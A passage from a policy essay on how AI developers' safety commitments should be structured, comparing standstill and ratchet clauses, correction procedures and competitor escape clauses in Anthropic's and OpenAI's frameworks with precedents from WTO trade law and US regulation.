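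It is also unclear whether a less ambitious policy would have been worse. Karnofsky thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, though he is unsure this was worth all the effort. He considers the safeguards for the next level up "not close to achievable" and says they created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He felt that pressure himself, but does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

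One critic who replied to him said that Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The critic had long argued that no AI company could soon protect its model weights from state-backed hackers, and thought that people outside Anthropic had made bad strategic decisions because they believed it would. If so, an opening promise that is too high does harm that the model leaves out, since it covers only what a developer does and not what other people expect of the developer.

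### Which clause for which promise

A standstill is the better default for a new promise. Its floor should be the level that would be justified even if the danger proved to be at the low end of expert estimates. Larkfield can then practise something stricter without having to decide whether to keep it permanently. This floor will soon be too low because models are becoming more capable, so the schedule should set dates for reviewing it.

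A ratchet makes sense where going too far costs little, where the right level is unlikely to fall, or where a developer has already tested the stricter level and has reason to distrust its future managers. It should count changes to the schedule and leave experiments alone. Larkfield might divide its five promises like this:

| Entry | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Standstill | The test is new, and the 20-point gap is partly a guess |
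| Weight security | Ratchet after a trial | Attackers seldom get weaker, but Larkfield has to find out whom it can keep out |
| Outside testing | Ratchet after a trial | A few releases would show whether longer tests find more |
| Holding back | Standstill | Larkfield would hardly ever extend the halt to training if it could never undo the extension |
| Risk report | Ratchet on what it discloses, standstill on how often it appears | More disclosure is usually cheap, but more frequent reports can be worse ones |

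The trial could be modelled on Viet Nam's three years under Annex 9-I, with a standstill until the ratchet starts. But a date alone is a poor way to end it, because Larkfield might not release a model in that time and would then learn nothing. For outside testing, the trial could instead last until three models have gone through the longer tests. Larkfield should say at the start what result would make it return to the earlier level, and someone with no stake in the outcome should confirm the new level before the ratchet locks it in.

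Anthropic has done something similar with outside review of its Risk Reports. Karnofsky calls such review high-stakes and experimental, since the company would find it hard to answer a reviewer's unreasonable public judgements without revealing secrets. Anthropic therefore set out to practise it immediately, but the February policy required it only for far more capable models. Karnofsky concedes that the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier, and says that it doesn't partly for lack of time.

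Larkfield should also get only one trial for each change. Otherwise it could call every improvement a trial and keep renewing the trial, and the ratchet would never apply.

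## Correcting a threshold that turns out to be wrong

A trial period helps only with mistakes that appear before it ends. In AI safety many will appear later, because developers are setting thresholds for abilities that no model has yet, to be measured with tests that nobody has written. A developer that binds itself now may discover in two years that it promised something useless or impossible and has no permitted way to stop following the commitment. This is the lock-in objection, and it applies to standstills as well as ratchets.

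### How mistakes build up

Suppose Larkfield estimates each year how many days of outside testing its models need. Its estimates are honest, and as likely to be too high as too low. If Larkfield can revise freely, it follows the latest estimate, and its mistakes roughly cancel out over the years. Under a ratchet, it has to follow the highest estimate it has ever made. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 days, the required number of days will on average be about 6 too high after five estimates and nearly 8 too high after ten.

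The drift would be smaller in practice, because later estimates should be better and a developer that misjudges something one year tends to misjudge it the same way the next. A standstill avoids the drift by keeping only the first estimate, but Larkfield made that estimate with the least evidence.

Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that too much caution reduces safety as well as costing money. A bad commitment takes up the time of the people who care most about safety. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose, and a rule that looks absurd can turn people against safety measures in general.

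Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. To meet it, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. He still thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that they drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping the company's own skilled engineers from stealing weights they were authorised to use, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the data limits.

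"It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," Karnofsky writes, but not hard to change every policy for any reason.

Setting the opening floor low, as a cautious standstill does, partly addresses this problem by making an excessive level less likely. If an entry measures the wrong thing, a low floor reduces the waste but doesn't correct the error.

Companies get locked into their commitments even without a ratchet clause. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and the company released it a year later. He says that "we can revise anytime" doesn't remotely describe the experience. The old policy had no separate process for correcting mistakes, so every correction required the same long argument as weakening a commitment. A formal procedure with deadlines could easily be faster.

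The objection shows that a one-way rule needs a way to correct mistakes, but not that the developer alone should decide what counts as a mistake, as companies do now.

### Four kinds of mistake

A commitment can set a threshold at the wrong level, use the wrong measure, require a safeguard that nobody can build, or guard against a risk that never materializes. Evidence that establishes one of these problems is little help in judging the others.

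If Anthropic's three-month interval between evaluations was a mistake, it was because the interval was too short. After missing it by three days in 2024, the company doubled it to six months. It said the extra days had let its teams refine their methods and get better results, and concluded more generally that its policy needed more flexibility. That is decent evidence for an interval longer than three months, but it hardly shows that the interval should be six months.

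Security against the most capable states is the clearest case of an unreachable safeguard. Anthropic's old policy never defined its higher security standards in detail, but people generally took them to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. RAND said its own top security level was impossible for now and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by a comparable amount.

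Some of Anthropic's harshest critics agree with him on this. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it and that people should still hold the company to account for publishing it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. The second, from April 2025, dropped it, even though OpenAI had rated several of its models, including o1, as a "medium" persuasion risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit a framework meant for severe harms, and said it would deal with the problem through other rules, such as its ban on using its models for political campaigning. That may be sensible, but it left persuasion without a threshold, and it isn't evidence that the danger was imaginary.

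In 2026, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy. This change is even harder to judge because the new version contains no explanation for it, as Williams and Freund point out. They guess that the company no longer thought these risks were likely to lead to catastrophe.

### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

Lawmakers have mostly classified AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, probably the best example of a measure that can go wrong. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

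Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, list the advantages of thresholds based on training compute. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, there are fairly authoritative ways to calculate it, and companies that run data centres may be able to check it. But it predicts risk poorly. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Developers are also shifting compute from training models to running them, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which makes it unclear whose compute to count. The figure also doesn't reflect how many people use the model or for what. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter, if lawmakers use it at all.

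Better algorithms can let dangerous models fall below a compute threshold, which is a reason to lower it, while cheaper hardware puts more and more harmless models above it, which is a reason to raise it. A strict one-way rule would let the EU lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ but never raise it to 10²⁶. If officials wanted to replace compute with a test of what models can do, they might never be able to prove that the new measure was at least as strict.

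Neither law has a one-way rule, and they handle correction differently. In the EU, the European Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its test performance or number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models.

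In California, only the legislature can change the figure. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year and recommend updates, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

The European design is better at correcting mistakes because it lets a regulator correct the classification of a single model without changing the rule for all the others. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to change the metric as well as the number, which the EU's mix of indicators partly allows. This flexibility requires discretion, and a developer writing its own policy should have much less of it than a regulator.

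### When it is expensive to admit crossing a threshold

A threshold can also bias the people who apply it. Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the stricter safeguards were in place. The company had no prospect of meeting the safeguard requirement for the highest thresholds, which created the pressure Karnofsky felt. He writes that declaring a model over a threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company" while doing the public little good.

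The pressure works because the evidence is so inconclusive. Karnofsky describes a wide "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low and nobody can yet show that it is high. He expects to be in that zone for a long time, and an honest person could defend either answer there.

Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the pause as a consequence. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, so he expects the people writing it to find honesty easier. A commenter, aysja, drew the opposite conclusion in a reply to him. If the prospect of a pause tempts a company to misjudge its own models, aysja argued, that is a reason to doubt that it can govern itself, and removing the pause leaves it free to release dangerous models openly. Aysja added that the conflict between profit and caution remains and will grow as models improve. Karnofsky answered that feeling an unhealthy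 pressure doesn't amount to a failure of governance. He said he was describing the psychological pressure people often feel not to admit they were wrong, rather than instructions from executives.

Later events give some support to both sides. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. By then, according to Williams and Freund's account of the rewritten policy, crossing that threshold mainly committed the company to pursue the goals in its own roadmap. As Karnofsky predicted, a company can more easily admit crossing a threshold when doing so requires so little of it. But OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity while its framework still required a halt, though the wording of that requirement left the company considerable room to continue.

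In both cases, the developer itself decided whether it had crossed the threshold. The change most worth making is to have outside judges decide instead. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that, when companies alone determine whether a rule covers them, hardly any may comply. Crossing a threshold would still have consequences for the developer, but outside judges would not bear them. A correction procedure would also help, because a company that can admit it has crossed the line and that the safeguard it promised is impossible has less need to pretend that it hasn't crossed.

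### A commitment nobody meant to make

Trade law has dealt with mistaken commitments for decades. Its best-known case arose from the services schedule that the United States agreed in 1994. The United States listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" and wrote "None" in the column for limits on cross-border supply, which meant that it would keep no such limits on those services.

Antigua and Barbuda, which had licensed many online casinos, complained to the WTO in 2003 that American laws against remote gambling broke this promise. The United States replied that it had never intended to open its gambling market and that "sporting" covered gambling anyway. The first panel had some sympathy but ruled that the scope of a commitment cannot depend on what a country meant at the time.

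In April 2005 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, agreed that the entry covered gambling. The standard classification behind the schedule lists gambling separately from sport, so the exclusion for sport did not cover gambling. A total ban on remote supply therefore counted as a quota of zero. The Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, which the GATS permits. The United States still lost because it could not show that it applied the ban evenly. A federal statute appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

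The United States did not change its laws, and in March 2007 another panel found that it had not complied. Two months later, the United States announced that it would withdraw the commitment under Article XXI of the GATS.

Article XXI lets a member withdraw any commitment that has been in force for three years. The member must give at least three months' notice and negotiate compensation with any member that says it is affected. The compensation consists of new commitments elsewhere, open to all members and intended to keep the overall level of commitments at least as favourable as before. If the talks fail, an affected member can go to arbitration. The withdrawing member must then provide the compensation the arbitrators find is due, or the affected member may withdraw equivalent commitments of its own.

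By the end of 2007 the United States had settled with the EU, Japan and Canada, offering them commitments in services such as warehousing and technical testing, but it did not settle with Antigua.

Antigua's award came from a separate proceeding over the United States' failure to comply with the 2005 ruling. Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by 3.4 billion dollars a year, and the United States suggested half a million. In December 2007 the arbitrators set the figure at 21 million, largely because a majority assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races. Antigua had too little trade to put much pressure on such a large economy, so the arbitrators allowed it to suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. Antigua got authorisation in 2013 but spent the following years seeking a settlement instead of retaliating.

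Under Article XXI, a government that withdraws a commitment owes the same compensation whether a clerk misread a classification or an industry lobbied for the change. This avoids arguments about motives, and the compensation requirement discourages frivolous withdrawals. Nobody gave a developer anything in exchange for its safety commitment, so there is no basis for calculating compensation. The closest equivalent would be for the developer to replace the lost protection with something just as good. Since the public can't retaliate any more effectively than Antigua could, someone has to judge the replacement before the old commitment lapses.

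### American rules that only tighten

US law contains some genuine one-way rules, and they differ a great deal in how they treat mistakes.

The strictest of these clauses covers household appliances. Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the Department of Energy must review each efficiency standard at least every six years, but may not change one to let a product use more energy. In January 2001 the department published a tougher standard for central air conditioners. The next administration replaced it with a weaker one before manufacturers had to comply. In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled against the replacement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025), the court held that a standard is established once the department publishes it, and that the law restricts the department's ability to weaken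 it "at any point thereafter".

The law has no general exception for a standard that proves to be a mistake, so officials who want a weaker one have to look for a way around the law. In 2020 the department created a new class of fast dishwashers that had no standard. In May 2025 it announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, most of them efficiency standards. It argued that the one-way rule protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, not the stricter ones the department had added later. The Congressional Research Service thinks this conflicts with parts of the 2004 ruling. The department has more support, from another appeals court, for its claim that it never had power over the water use of dishwashers. In September 2025 most of these changes were still proposals.

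Congress had an easier route, because the rule binds the department and not Congress. On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that struck down four of the previous administration's appliance rules, as Solano reports in *A Year After DOE's Efficiency Rollback, Four Rules Are Gone for Good*. One of them had set energy limits for tankless water heaters, according to CEI, a free-market group that campaigned for the repeal. Under the law that Congress used, an agency can't simply issue a repealed rule again, so the repeals are also hard to reverse.

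The fight continued in 2026:

- In June the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider its approval of standards for furnaces and commercial water heaters. The government had changed its mind about their legality, Farah (2026) explains in *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*.
- In July the department proposed changing the process by which it sets standards. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents this as a way to protect consumer choice.
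- In August an appeals court threw out the 2024 standards for stoves and ovens because the department had improperly bypassed public comment, according to KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*.
- In September a Senate committee heard testimony on a bill that would make new standards much harder to set and open a path to weakening old ones, as Dalban (2026) reports in *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards*.

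The one-way rule has made it slow and legally risky for the department to weaken its own standards, but it has not stopped courts from cancelling standards that the department adopted badly, or Congress from cancelling those it dislikes. ASAP's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks* (2026) lists New York, Vermont, Colorado and Hawaii among the states with backstop laws, which keep a standard in force if the federal one is cancelled. But if the department removes only the latest standard and leaves an older, weaker one in place, federal law still overrides the states.

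The opponents mostly object to the standards themselves and would probably have fought them under any rule. The rule's rigidity therefore probably didn't provoke the attack, even though Karnofsky's warning about backlash would suggest it did.

The Clean Water Act handles mistakes much better. Factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge into rivers, and since 1987 the Act has generally forbidden a new permit to set weaker limits than the old one. It lists exceptions, of which the main ones are these:

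- The plant has changed substantially since it got the permit.
- New information would have justified a weaker limit at the start. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information.
- The agency made a technical mistake or misread the law, in certain permits that it based on case-by-case judgement.
- Events outside the plant's control make a weaker limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy is available.
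- The plant installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still could not meet the limit. The new limit may then reflect what the plant actually achieved.

Even then, the new limit may not be looser than the national guidelines allow or cause the river to breach its water quality standard. An AI developer could borrow most of this list. Excluding new test methods is particularly useful because it prevents a company from switching to a gentler test and presenting the result as a discovery. The last exception deals sensibly with unreachable safeguards, since the plant must try to meet its limit before the limit can be relaxed.

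The Delaney Clause of 1958 shows what happens when a threshold allows no exceptions. It forbade any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", at any dose. Chemists then learned to detect ever smaller traces, so the rule grew stricter without anyone deciding that it should. In 1987 an appeals court ruled that a parallel clause for colour additives barred two dyes, although the government estimated their lifetime cancer risks at one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. The Delaney Clause also covered some pesticide residues, so it could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use.

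Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996, 38 years after passing it, and held them instead to a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, although it said the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

AI thresholds could tighten in the same way, without any change to their wording. As testers get better at drawing out a model's abilities, more models will meet the same threshold. Often that will be right, because the models had those abilities all along. But if a threshold counts any measurable help with a dangerous task, models that help only about as much as a textbook will eventually meet it as tests improve.

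### A correction procedure for Larkfield

Larkfield could add the following terms to its schedule.

1. **Grounds.** Larkfield may apply to change an entry only because the level is wrong, the measure is wrong, nobody can build the safeguard, or the risk has not appeared. Cost, delay and the behaviour of competitors are not grounds.
2. **Evidence.** Larkfield has to prove its case. It must rely on information it lacked when it bound the entry or identify an error in its original reasoning. A new test counts only after Larkfield has run it alongside the old one.
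3. **Notice.** Larkfield publishes the old text, the proposed text and its reasons at least 90 days before the change, and names any model that the change would affect. The old entry stays in force in the meantime.
4. **Review.** Three experts with no financial stake in Larkfield, chosen by an outside body, see the full evidence and publish their decision within those 90 days. Two of them must agree.
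5. **Replacement.** The new entry must protect people at least as well against the same danger, so far as anyone can achieve this.
6. **Models already in training.** The old entry continues to cover any model whose training began before the notice, unless all three reviewers agree otherwise.
7. **Expiry.** The change lapses after a year and the old text returns, unless the reviewers renew the change or make it permanent.

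The evidence and the replacement depend on the kind of mistake.

| Mistake | What Larkfield must show | What replaces the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong level | Results that would have justified a different figure from the start | The new figure, with a cheaper check to cover the gap |
| Wrong measure | Models that the old measure puts on the wrong side of the line | A measure that still catches every model the reviewers consider dangerous |
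| Unreachable safeguard | A serious attempt that failed, or outside evidence that nobody can succeed yet | The best level anyone has achieved, with limits on how Larkfield uses the model |
| Absent risk | Capable models in wide use, good monitoring and no sign of the harm | Continued monitoring, and a trigger that restores the entry |

The sixth term will be the least popular with developers. Mistakes often come to light only when a model reaches a threshold, which is when Larkfield would most want relief but also has the most reason to see a mistake where there is none. Requiring all three reviewers to agree still allows a correction when the error is so plain that nobody would defend it.

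The fourth term may be the hardest to carry out. Karnofsky says Anthropic has struggled to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, because many of its employees mix socially with people in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to those organisations. He also expects government agencies to avoid giving public opinions on particular companies. If there were an outside body to choose the reviewers, it would help with the conflicts of interest.

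Notice can help even without reviewers. Karnofsky recalls that when Anthropic's staff considered weakening a filter, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report. He thinks this discouraged changes that would raise the risk, without ruling any out.

### Two mistakes put through the procedure

Suppose Anthropic had used these terms in 2024 to lengthen its evaluation interval from three months to six. It would have argued that the interval was set at the wrong level, and cited as evidence the round in which three extra days produced better tests. The reviewers would probably have accepted that three months was too short for careful work. They would then have asked why the company needed twice as long, and whether more staff could do the job in the old interval.

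They would also look at what happened between tests. Anthropic's policy required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, so a much larger model would not have gone untested for six months. But improvements that need little extra compute, such as better tools or fine-tuning, could have. A quick screening test at three months, with the full evaluation at six, would cover most of these improvements. The reviewers could approve that within 90 days. A year later, the expiry term would require Anthropic to defend the longer interval again, and if models were improving faster by then, six months might no longer be reasonable.

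Security against leading states is much harder. Anthropic could cite RAND as outside evidence that nobody can yet provide the highest level of security. It could not call this new information, since critics such as Habryka had been telling its employees for years that the target could not be met. But an error in the original reasoning also counts under the second term, and Anthropic could fairly say that it had overestimated what a company could achieve.

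The reviewers would then have to consider that the old policy promised security *or* a pause, and only the security is impossible. If a stolen model could cause a catastrophe and nobody can protect it from theft, pausing may be the right response. An unreachable safeguard would show that the whole entry was mistaken only if the danger were too small to justify a pause, and Anthropic did not argue that it was.

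The reviewers might let Anthropic replace the impossible standard with the strongest security anyone has achieved, and require it to keep fewer copies of the weights and restrict who can use the model. They would renew this exception each year only if the original standard remained out of reach. They would have no grounds to let Anthropic train and release such models as if the weights were safe. Anthropic's remaining argument, that less careful companies would carry on regardless, may be good, but it is not evidence that the original threshold was wrong.

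## Allowing for competitors that do not follow

Larkfield's correction procedure excludes competitors' behaviour as a ground for changing an entry, because a careless rival does not make a threshold wrong. But if another developer sells a similar model without the promised filters, Larkfield may lose customers by keeping its own, while the public gains little. AI companies have written several escape clauses for this situation since 2023.

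### From a last resort to an ordinary exception

METR's 2023 post introducing these policies contained a sample clause, which Karnofsky reproduces in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The clause would let a developer keep building more powerful models despite its own limits if it believed that other developers' progress posed unacceptably high risks. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was "no longer safe".

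Few companies would want to make that statement, so the clause would be hard to abuse. It might also be hard to use honestly, because a company in Karnofsky's grey zone, unsure how high the risk is, can't truthfully announce an immediate danger of catastrophe. Karnofsky now thinks the wording was based on an overestimate of how much companies would learn from capability tests, and he would soften it today. He still thinks these policies were never meant to make responsible developers slow down alone.

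Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, had a similarly narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, and AI would help stop it. Anthropic would loosen its own restrictions only in consultation with governments.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the October 2024 version was much broader. It covered any rival, not just a bad actor, that had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation, but it no longer promised to consult governments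 before acting.

OpenAI's first framework had no competitor clause. The April 2025 version has one, and OpenAI attaches these conditions to it:

- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards.
- It may adjust its safeguards only in that area of capability.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
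- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out OpenAI's clause when it appeared. Its conditions are still better than those in Anthropic's second version, because a forecast about a rival isn't enough to trigger it and OpenAI may not drop all the way to the rival's level. The main weaknesses are that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met and that the adjustment has no end date.

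The framework also lets OpenAI take rivals' safeguards into account without meeting the conditions above. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence about rivals' safeguards. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival's are weak, without invoking the clause.

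In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document for its legal obligations but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. It used that framework to rate Astra in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) describes a framework for its training safeguards as work in progress.

### Thresholds that rise when a rival releases a model

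Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety policies in October 2025 compared their risks with those of competitors' models, openly or by implication. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September but could still adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

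Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model met the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival releases a model that could help with the same attack, Meta's model is no longer essential to the attack, so it may fall below the threshold even though it hasn't changed. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks also measured what a model adds to existing tools, which may include other companies' models.

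A relative threshold like this works as an escape clause that nobody has to invoke or announce. A standstill on the wording wouldn't prevent this, because the level of danger allowed rises while the wording stays the same. Larkfield can avoid the problem by comparing its models with the tools available on a fixed date, as its biological threshold should already do.

### Starting low and promising to rise

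Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if competitors lagged. Since its February 2026 rewrite, the company starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic sets out three commitments, in which "highly capable" roughly means able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

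| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
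| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything |

Neither promise to delay covers the case in which several developers are close together and one of them is careless. That is probably the most likely case, and it is the one that worries Anthropic most. The word "every" in the second commitment also means that one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it.

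The new starting point matters most when information is poor, which Anthropic expects to happen often. When there are doubts about a rival, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the old policy kept the stricter ones.

The Risk Reports keep some of the procedure of an escape clause. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which obliges it to consider a pause but not to carry one out.

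### Does matching a careless rival add risk?

Companies defend these clauses by arguing that a safeguard achieves little once a similar model is available without it. The argument is plausible, but Williams and colleagues show how much a company would need to know before relying on it.

The company would first have to establish that the rival's model is as capable. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and a rival may exaggerate what its model can do. The company would then have to assess safeguards that the rival has good reasons to keep secret. Competitive pressure will tend to bias both estimates toward the answer that lets the company loosen its own commitments.

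Even with perfect information, the argument works for only some dangers, and it works best for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from an unguarded model, adding a filter to another model may not change much, provided that the terrorist knows about the unguarded model, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two assumptions and think the third is unlikely to hold.

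The argument is weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, because more people are exposed if a second company relaxes. It fails almost completely for models that might escape human control. If two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second company adds almost as much risk as the first.

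### Emergency protection in trade

Trade law also has an escape clause for competitive pressure. Under Article XIX of the GATT and the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, a government may exceed a tariff ceiling if a surge of imports causes or threatens serious injury to a domestic industry. Trade lawyers call such temporary import restrictions *safeguard measures*, a term unrelated to AI safeguards.

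The government must first investigate, let importers and exporters present evidence, and publish its findings. The restriction can last up to four years, or eight if extended, and developing countries can keep one for up to ten. If it lasts more than a year, the government must relax it gradually. Exporting countries can seek compensation and, if talks fail, withdraw concessions of equal value, though often only after three years.

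In March 2002, the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30% on many steel products, relying on an investigation by its own trade commission. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and President Bush lifted them in December, with the EU about to retaliate. By then they had protected American steelmakers for about 20 months, and the United States did not have to compensate anyone for that period. Similarly, a developer that relaxed its commitment first and faced an outside check later could release its model and keep the customers even if the reviewers eventually ruled against it.

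Trade agreements also rely on reciprocity. An injured country, as Antigua was, can get permission to retaliate against the country that broke its promise, which gives that country a reason to comply. AI companies' competitor clauses are also reciprocal, but the response they allow harms the public more than the rival. If Larkfield drops a filter because Penhale, an invented rival, has none, the public bears the extra risk, while Penhale loses only its cost advantage over Larkfield. That loss might persuade Penhale that carelessness no longer gives it an advantage, but it might equally persuade Penhale to cut its safeguards further.

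Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards is a better form of reciprocity. A developer that improves its safeguards usually bears the burden alone, but if its rivals have promised to follow, they will soon bear it too. Such a promise also gives the developer a reason to publish its improvements, since rivals need evidence of them before the promise applies.

### Whether an exit encourages people to enter

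Economists and political scientists have argued that escape clauses can make an agreement stronger overall, even though they weaken its written terms. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that can't predict how hard their industries will press for protection. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure may break the agreement, and governments that foresee this may never sign. An escape clause lets the government accept a penalty, raise its tariff for a while and then return to the agreement. The penalty has to be large enough that governments don't use the clause whenever they like, but small enough that they prefer using it to breaking the agreement.

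Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested the idea in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* by studying antidumping duties, which a country can impose on goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. WTO rules permit these duties, but a country needs its own antidumping system to use them, so only some countries have this flexibility in practice. A government that plans to open its markets may set up such a system first, which would bias a simple comparison, so Kucik and Reinhardt modelled the decision to adopt a system together with its effects. Countries with a working system were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs.

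This is fairly good evidence for trade, though it depends on how well the model captures governments' reasons for adopting a system. Antidumping is a useful comparison for AI because it responds to a competitor's conduct. But Anthropic, the one AI company that tried a broad escape clause, is a counterexample, because it gave up its promise to pause without ever having used the clause. The companies' clauses also carry only a light penalty, since a public acknowledgement is embarrassing but nobody withdraws anything from the company in return.

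### Three developers and one falling floor

Suppose Larkfield gives each outside group 20 working days to test a model, Penhale gives 16 days, and a third developer, Ostler, gives 10. Each may shorten its testing period to match its laxest rival.

If Larkfield and Penhale could see each other's practices perfectly, they would drop to 10 days of testing and the process would stop. But they can't see everything their rivals do, so suppose each underestimates its rivals' testing by 2 days.

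| Round | Larkfield | Penhale | Ostler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, Larkfield and Penhale think Ostler tests for 8 days, so they test for 8 days too. Ostler then thinks they test for only 6, and Larkfield and Penhale each think the same of the other. After five rounds nobody tests at all, although no developer has broken the rule or knowingly undercut another.

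OpenAI's condition that it stay above its rival helps, but may not be enough. If each developer stays 1 day above its estimate of the laxest rival, the level eventually falls by 1 day a round instead of 2. The level stops falling only if the margin is at least as large as the error in the estimate.

The same error does much less harm if the developers promise to match the *strictest* rival. Penhale and Ostler would think that Larkfield tests for 18 days, so they would raise their own testing to 18 days and keep it there. The error adds 2 days of testing only once.

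Larkfield could still have an escape clause if it added three protections. The first is that an outside body must publish a finding on what Ostler actually does before Larkfield relaxes its commitment. If the body confirms that Ostler tests for 10 days, Larkfield and Penhale can't justify dropping to 8. If Ostler refuses to open its records, the body would have to rely on what it can test from outside. It can probe the filters on a released model, but it can't easily determine how many days Ostler spent testing that model. If the body can't reach a finding, Larkfield should have to stay at 20 days.

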